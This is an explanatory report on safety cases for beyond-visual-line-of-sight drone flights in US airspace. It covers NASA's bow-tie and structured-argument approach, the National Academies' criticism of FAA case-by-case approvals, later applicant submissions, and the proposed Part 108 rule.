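Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the radar misses 1 intruder in 10 and that the manoeuvre fails 1 time in 10 when the crew has been warned. Both have to work, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. With an intruder on 1 day in 100, the chance of failure is 0.01 × 0.19, or 19 in 10,000, which is 19 times the figure for independent barriers. A second source of warning, such as an observer, would reduce the dependence. The argument for diverse data therefore matters more here than the argument for diverse equipment.

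### What the FAA asked to see

Denney and colleagues say the FAA's reviewers wanted an overall picture of how the barriers would work and how much they would reduce the risk. For a few barriers, such as radar surveillance, the reviewers also wanted details of the individual controls.

AdvoCATE could simplify the safety architecture by hiding the controls and showing only the barriers on each path. The applicants used this overview to explain the safety measures and to estimate the risk quickly. They considered such views instrumental in getting the approval, although that is their judgement and not the FAA's. The people running the flights needed a list of their own duties. For them, AdvoCATE could produce a table of the barriers assigned to each crew member, which could serve as a basis for checklists.

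The FAA required more assurance that the critical barriers were fit for purpose, and the applicants supplied structured arguments. In the Arctic case, Denney and Pai had drawn up the argument only after the approval. This time the FAA's review included arguments, though only for the parts of the operation where the applicants thought they were most needed.

Denney and Pai's 2017 slides outline the argument for surveillance. Its main claim is that ground-based surveillance can adequately detect and track intruders. The supporting claims and evidence cover:

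- detection and tracking by the radar, including in the blind cone directly above it;
- tracking of aircraft that broadcast their own position;
- the display that shows the traffic to the range safety staff, and its calibration;
- the equipment that each drone must carry;
- weather clear enough for people to see approaching aircraft;
- checks before each flight.

A good reliability figure for the radar would support only part of this, because the display could still be badly calibrated or the intruder could be in the blind cone. Clothier and colleagues thought arguments were most useful where the applicant could not easily quantify something, and less useful where good data existed, such as on component failure rates.

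The approval shows that the FAA was willing to accept a safety case containing structured arguments, but not how much those arguments influenced the decision, because the FAA received them together with the bow ties, the risk ratings and the test evidence.

### The five tiers that came afterwards

Clothier and colleagues called the combination of bow ties and structured arguments a Risk Informed Safety Case. They also proposed a five-tier framework for organising the arguments, based on their experience with large safety cases, and illustrated it with the California trials. The case that the FAA approved did not use the tiers, but they planned to use them for later ones.

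| Tier | What the applicant has to show | Example from the California trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall safety | The operation manages all its hazards and their consequences | Mid-air collisions and collisions with the ground |
| 2. Profile of risks | Every path to a given consequence has an acceptable residual risk | All the ways in which a drone could hit a crewed aircraft |
| 3. Individual risks | The barriers on one path are sufficient and independent | Surveillance and avoidance protect against an intruder |
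| 4. Barriers | Each barrier does its job | Surveillance detects aircraft with and without transponders |
| 5. Controls | Each control works reliably, and people can check that it does | The crew can verify the radar's performance |

A claim at the bottom of one tier becomes the main claim of the next. A reviewer who doubts that the risk of collision is acceptable can follow the reasoning down to the radar and ask for its test results. Denney and Pai noted that an applicant could write one argument covering everything, but in practice they had found it more useful to concentrate on weak points, such as a path with only one barrier or a calculation that assumed independence.

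They expected the upper tiers to be much the same across operations, and the lower ones to differ. They compared the California trials with a gas company's use of a ScanEagle to inspect wells and pipelines in Queensland, Australia. The ScanEagle was heavier than the California drones and flew higher, so it was more likely to kill anyone it fell on, but it flew over fewer people and probably met less air traffic. The area was also too large for ground radar to be practical. An applicant there could reuse the claim that the operation manages the risk of collision, but would need different barriers to support it.

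### Which flight was first?

Denney and Pai described the California approval as a first in several ways, not all of them correct. In his 2024 slides, Denney called it the "First BVLOS flight approved by FAA in National Airspace System". This is incorrect, because the Arctic flights of 2013 had already crossed US airspace beyond visual line of sight. His slides also list safety cases for Wainwright in Alaska and for Reno-Stead, a working airport without a control tower.

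The 2017 slides describe the UTM case more narrowly, as the first approved civil safety case for BVLOS flights using GBDAA in US airspace. The Arctic case in the same slides also fits that description.

ASDNews' *1st-ever FAA-approved 'Beyond-Visual-Line-of-Sight' drone* (2019) made a similar claim. It reported that a 3.87-mile inspection of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline on 31 July 2019 was the first BVLOS drone operation without visual observers. The Arctic crossings also had no observers along the corridor, so this claim could hold only if it were narrowed, for example to flights over land.

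Denney, Pai and Whiteside made a more careful claim. As far as they knew, theirs was the first approved safety case for "true BVLOS operations" with several small drones, in airspace open to other aircraft, over sparsely populated land in the United States. The Arctic crossings do not contradict this, because they were flown over water, one aircraft at a time.

The October 2016 flights at Reno-Stead come closer. HSToday listed them as the first UTM demonstration of multiple drones flying beyond their pilots' sight, which suggests that NASA had not yet flown one at Crows Landing. But the Reno flights used observers, and the word "true" may be meant to exclude such flights, in which case the claim is plausible.

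## Criticism of case-by-case approval and the rules that followed

The Arctic and California approvals each depended on FAA reviewers' judgement of a single operation. In 2016 Congress called for a study of how probabilistic risk assessment could help bring unmanned aircraft into the national airspace. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, concluded in 2018 that the FAA's case-by-case approvals relied too heavily on individual opinion and that applicants could not tell in advance what would satisfy the agency.

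### Expert opinion and uncertain outcomes

The main criticism appears in *Evolving the Decision-Making Paradigm*, a chapter of a 2018 report by a National Academies committee. The committee accepted that the FAA's five-phase method was systematic but called it "fundamentally qualitative and subjective". Panels of experts estimated the likelihood and severity of accidents because unmanned aircraft had too short a history to provide the figures, and different experts could rate the same risk differently. The committee also thought the FAA lacked the breadth of expertise needed for these judgements.

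The committee objected to risk matrices partly on mathematical grounds. Grades such as "remote" rank risks but do not measure how far apart they are. Suppose "remote" covers everything from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 10,000. Hazards that occur on 1 flight in 1,100 and 1 in 9,900 get the same grade, although the first is nine times as likely. A hazard at 1 in 10,100 gets a lower grade than the one at 1 in 9,900, although it is almost as likely. Analysts also cannot add up ten "low" ratings to find out whether the operation as a whole is low risk. The committee considered matrices useful mainly for communication, and only if analysts carefully explained the judgements behind them.

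The committee described the COA process as opaque, with an outcome that "can never be assured and certainly is not repeatable". Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for drones under 55 pounds, at first allowed only daytime flights below 400 feet and within the pilot's sight. Most other small-drone flights needed a waiver, and few applicants had the data to support one.

In the 2018 chapter *Current Practices*, a National Academies committee pointed out that a regulator can demand data while refusing the flights that would produce them. It blamed much of the FAA's caution on a fear of making mistakes. It also wrote that the FAA had effectively disregarded a detailed safety assessment for small drones in the Arctic, though the agency did approve the MIZOPEX corridor flights.

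### The case for numbers

The committee wanted the FAA to move within five years to probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the chance of each chain of failures that could cause harm. Applicants would do the analysis and pay for it, and the FAA would check it, much as applicants and regulators in the US already do for nuclear plants and new drugs. The committee also wanted the FAA to update its rules within 18 to 36 months so that few operators would need a waiver or COA.

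Where data were too scarce for a credible estimate, the committee recommended comparing the flight's risk with risks people already accept. Birds sometimes bring down aircraft, for example, but the FAA does not ground aircraft because of them. The committee also wanted the FAA to count benefits outside aviation. If a drone inspects a phone mast so that nobody has to climb it, the climbers' lives saved could outweigh a small added risk in the air.

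Numbers can also rest on opinion, as the committee's own account of the safety target for airliners shows. The target is one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. It comes from a rate of about one catastrophic accident in a million, a tenth of them due to system failures, divided among 100 assumed ways for the aircraft to fail:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The committee called each of these inputs a supposition. It also conceded that the risks from human error and software are hard to quantify, and suggested that the FAA might manage them through separate procedures instead of including them in the calculation.

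Denney and Pai's position is close to the committee's, and the two sides differ mainly over what to do when a number is missing. Denney, Pai and Clothier preferred measurement where good data existed, and the calculation they attached to their bow-tie diagrams is a simple probabilistic analysis. The committee mentioned bow ties as a possible basis for quantitative modelling.

If nobody knows how often a radar operator overlooks an aircraft on the display, the committee would have the applicant compare the flight with a similar one whose risk is known. Denney and Pai would have the applicant argue that the barrier is good enough, citing the operator's training, the display tests and the second display. The comparison works only if the two flights are alike, and the argument does not produce a failure rate. The reviewer has to make a judgement with either method, but a structured argument shows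 where that judgement comes in.

### Do structured arguments help a reviewer?

Denney and colleagues had conceded in 2014 that their belief in easier comprehension needed more research. In a NASA-sponsored study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. ("Assurance case" is a broader term that includes safety cases.) They identified seven benefits that supporters claim and collected the evidence for and against each one. The study can show what experienced people believe and why, but it did not test whether reviewers find more mistakes with a structured argument than without one.

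In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, reviewed proposals for calculating a numerical level of confidence in an argument's conclusion. They constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results, and found that proponents usually supported their proposals with a worked example rather than an experiment. These results are a reason to doubt that an applicant can satisfy the National Academies by converting a written argument into a number, though they don't count against written arguments themselves.

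Researchers could directly test whether structured arguments help reviewers by giving two groups the same safety case with hidden flaws, and giving only one group the argument diagram. Without that kind of evidence, the claim that structured arguments help rests on plausible reasoning and users' experience.

### What later applicants submitted

The FAA sponsored *UAS Test Data Collection and Analysis* (2020), a study by ASSURE, its research alliance for unmanned aircraft, of how to make safety cases more consistent. The researchers came from universities and drone test sites. The study reported that some applicants gave the FAA no safety information, while others supplied detailed analysis and data. It also reported that many did not understand how to build a safety case, and that applicants commonly failed because they had overlooked relevant risks or done too little testing.

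ASSURE proposed a process in four phases, which Virginia Tech's test site had developed while seeking Part 107 waivers:

1. **Define the operation.** The applicant describes the flights, identifies the hazards and chooses safety measures, then repeats the exercise until the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. **Collect data.** The applicant tests the measures against criteria set in advance. If a measure fails, the applicant goes back to the first phase.
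3. **Assemble the safety case.** A written summary brings together the risk assessment, test reports and manuals.
4. **Seek approval.** The applicant submits the documents and, ideally, meets the FAA's reviewers to explain them.

The second phase has the circular problem that the National Academies described. A test flight may itself break the ordinary rules, so the applicant may need one safety case to collect the data for another.

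ASSURE wanted reviewers to be able to trace each safety measure to the test that supports it, as they can in a structured argument, but it expected the safety case to consist mainly of narrative documents with attachments. None of the six figures in its report is a bow-tie or GSN diagram, and the bibliography lists nothing by Denney or Pai.

NASA Langley prepared a much fuller case for flights near its own buildings, where small drones stood in for air taxis. In *Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (sUAS)* (2023), Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues asked the FAA to let up to three drones fly BVLOS at once without visual observers. The FAA had already approved BVLOS flights there with observers. The drones would stay at or below 400 feet, and an agreement with the neighbouring air force base kept crewed aircraft at or above 900 feet over the range.

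Langley proposed replacing observers with radars and with receivers that pick up the positions aircraft broadcast. It expected the main radar to track light aircraft at least five miles away, which gives about two minutes' warning at 120 knots. The Arctic crews had needed more than seven minutes because their aircraft had to fly out of a long corridor. A Langley drone only had to descend below the top of a nearby 250-foot steel gantry, or land.

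The safety case covers 11 hazards, three of which show how much the risk codes leave out. Severity I is the worst, likelihood falls from A to E, and risk code 1 is the most serious.

| Hazard | Before safety measures | After safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft | I, C: code 1 | I, D: code 3 |
| Degraded ground surveillance | III, C: code 3 | IV, C: code 3 |
| Unrecoverable failure of a drone or its control station | II, D: code 2 | II, D: code 3 |

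All the measures together lower the likelihood of a mid-air collision by one grade, which does not show whether they halve the risk or cut it a hundredfold. For degraded surveillance, the severity improves but the code stays the same. For an unrecoverable failure, the code improves although neither severity nor likelihood changes. Other hazards rated II, D have code 3, so the "before" entry for this failure is probably a mistake.

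Langley's document shares some terms with Denney and Pai's, including "barriers" and "threat volume". But its reference list does not include their work, and none of its 49 figures is titled as a bow tie or a structured argument. Langley followed the FAA's prescribed format, as Denney and Pai had in the Arctic. The document is a request, so it does not show that the FAA approved the flights. Langley was still testing its radars when it wrote this version.

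### One safety case for one place

Much of the evidence from Langley applies only there. Coldsnow and colleagues analysed local air traffic, relied on an agreement with one air base and placed the radars to suit particular buildings. An operator in another city would have to do most of this again. Staffing also hinders growth. With a different person in each role, three drones would need at least eight people: three pilots, a safety officer, a test manager, a radar operator, an airspace monitor and someone to service the aircraft.

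With Denney and Pai's tiers, an applicant could reuse the upper part of a safety argument. Under the FAA's Near-Term Approval Process, a company can instead have the FAA evaluate its drone traffic service, and operators can then rely on the accepted service in later applications. Such services grew out of the UTM (unmanned aircraft system traffic management) concept that NASA was testing in California.

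This avoids examining the same software for every operator, but each operator still has to justify the aircraft, the crew and the location. A service that coordinates drones' flight plans also does not by itself detect a crop duster without a transponder.

### The rule proposed in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed general rules for BVLOS flights at low altitude and for the traffic services that support them. The flight rules would form a new Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations. Operators would no longer need waivers or exemptions for routine flights below 400 feet with aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

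The rule was not yet in force in early December 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the FAA had sent the final text to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The final text, which the FAA had not made public in July, may differ from the proposal.

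The proposed Part 108 rule would change which aircraft must avoid which. Adams and Reese's *Part 108 Update*, a law firm's summary, lists the exceptions to a drone's right of way, including Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, and Category 5 areas, which are the most densely populated.

| Crewed aircraft | Who gives way | Must the drone be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast? |
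|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position | The drone | Only in Class B or C airspace or over a Category 5 area |
| Does not broadcast, and is in Class B or C airspace or over a Category 5 area | The drone | Yes |
| Does not broadcast, and is taking off or landing elsewhere | The drone | No |
| Does not broadcast, in any other situation | The crewed aircraft | No |

In both of Denney and Pai's safety cases, the unmanned aircraft's crew had to find non-cooperative aircraft and keep clear of them. Under the proposal, that duty would shift to the other aircraft's pilot in much of the country, although a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit. The third row is also a problem, because a drone near a rural airstrip would have to give way to aircraft it isn't required to be able to detect. Safety there would depend on something else, such as keeping drones away from the traffic circuit.

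Right of way was the most disputed part of the proposal. The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, more than half of them about right of way, and reopened public comment on that subject in January 2026. The following month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FAA set technical milestones and define federal and private roles for ensuring that drones can communicate with other aircraft and avoid them. The Department of Transportation agreed.

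### Flights that would still need their own case

Until a final rule takes effect, drone operators normally still need individual approval. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) confirms that they need a waiver or exemption to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and must show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft.

Under Part 108 as proposed, flights above 400 feet or with aircraft heavier than 1,320 pounds would still need separate permission. Flights within those limits would also face some individual review. According to another law firm's summary, Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, more complex operations would need a certificate, and the FAA would still have to approve the operating area.

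The Arctic aircraft crossed their corridor at 1,000 to 1,500 feet, so the proposed rule would not cover a repeat of that mission. The California range reached 700 feet, and flights in its upper part would also be too high. Langley's flights would meet the height limit and take place in Class D airspace, the kind around smaller airports with control towers, where the proposal does not require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast. Unless the site counted as a Category 5 area, the rule would not require the radars central to Langley's safety case.
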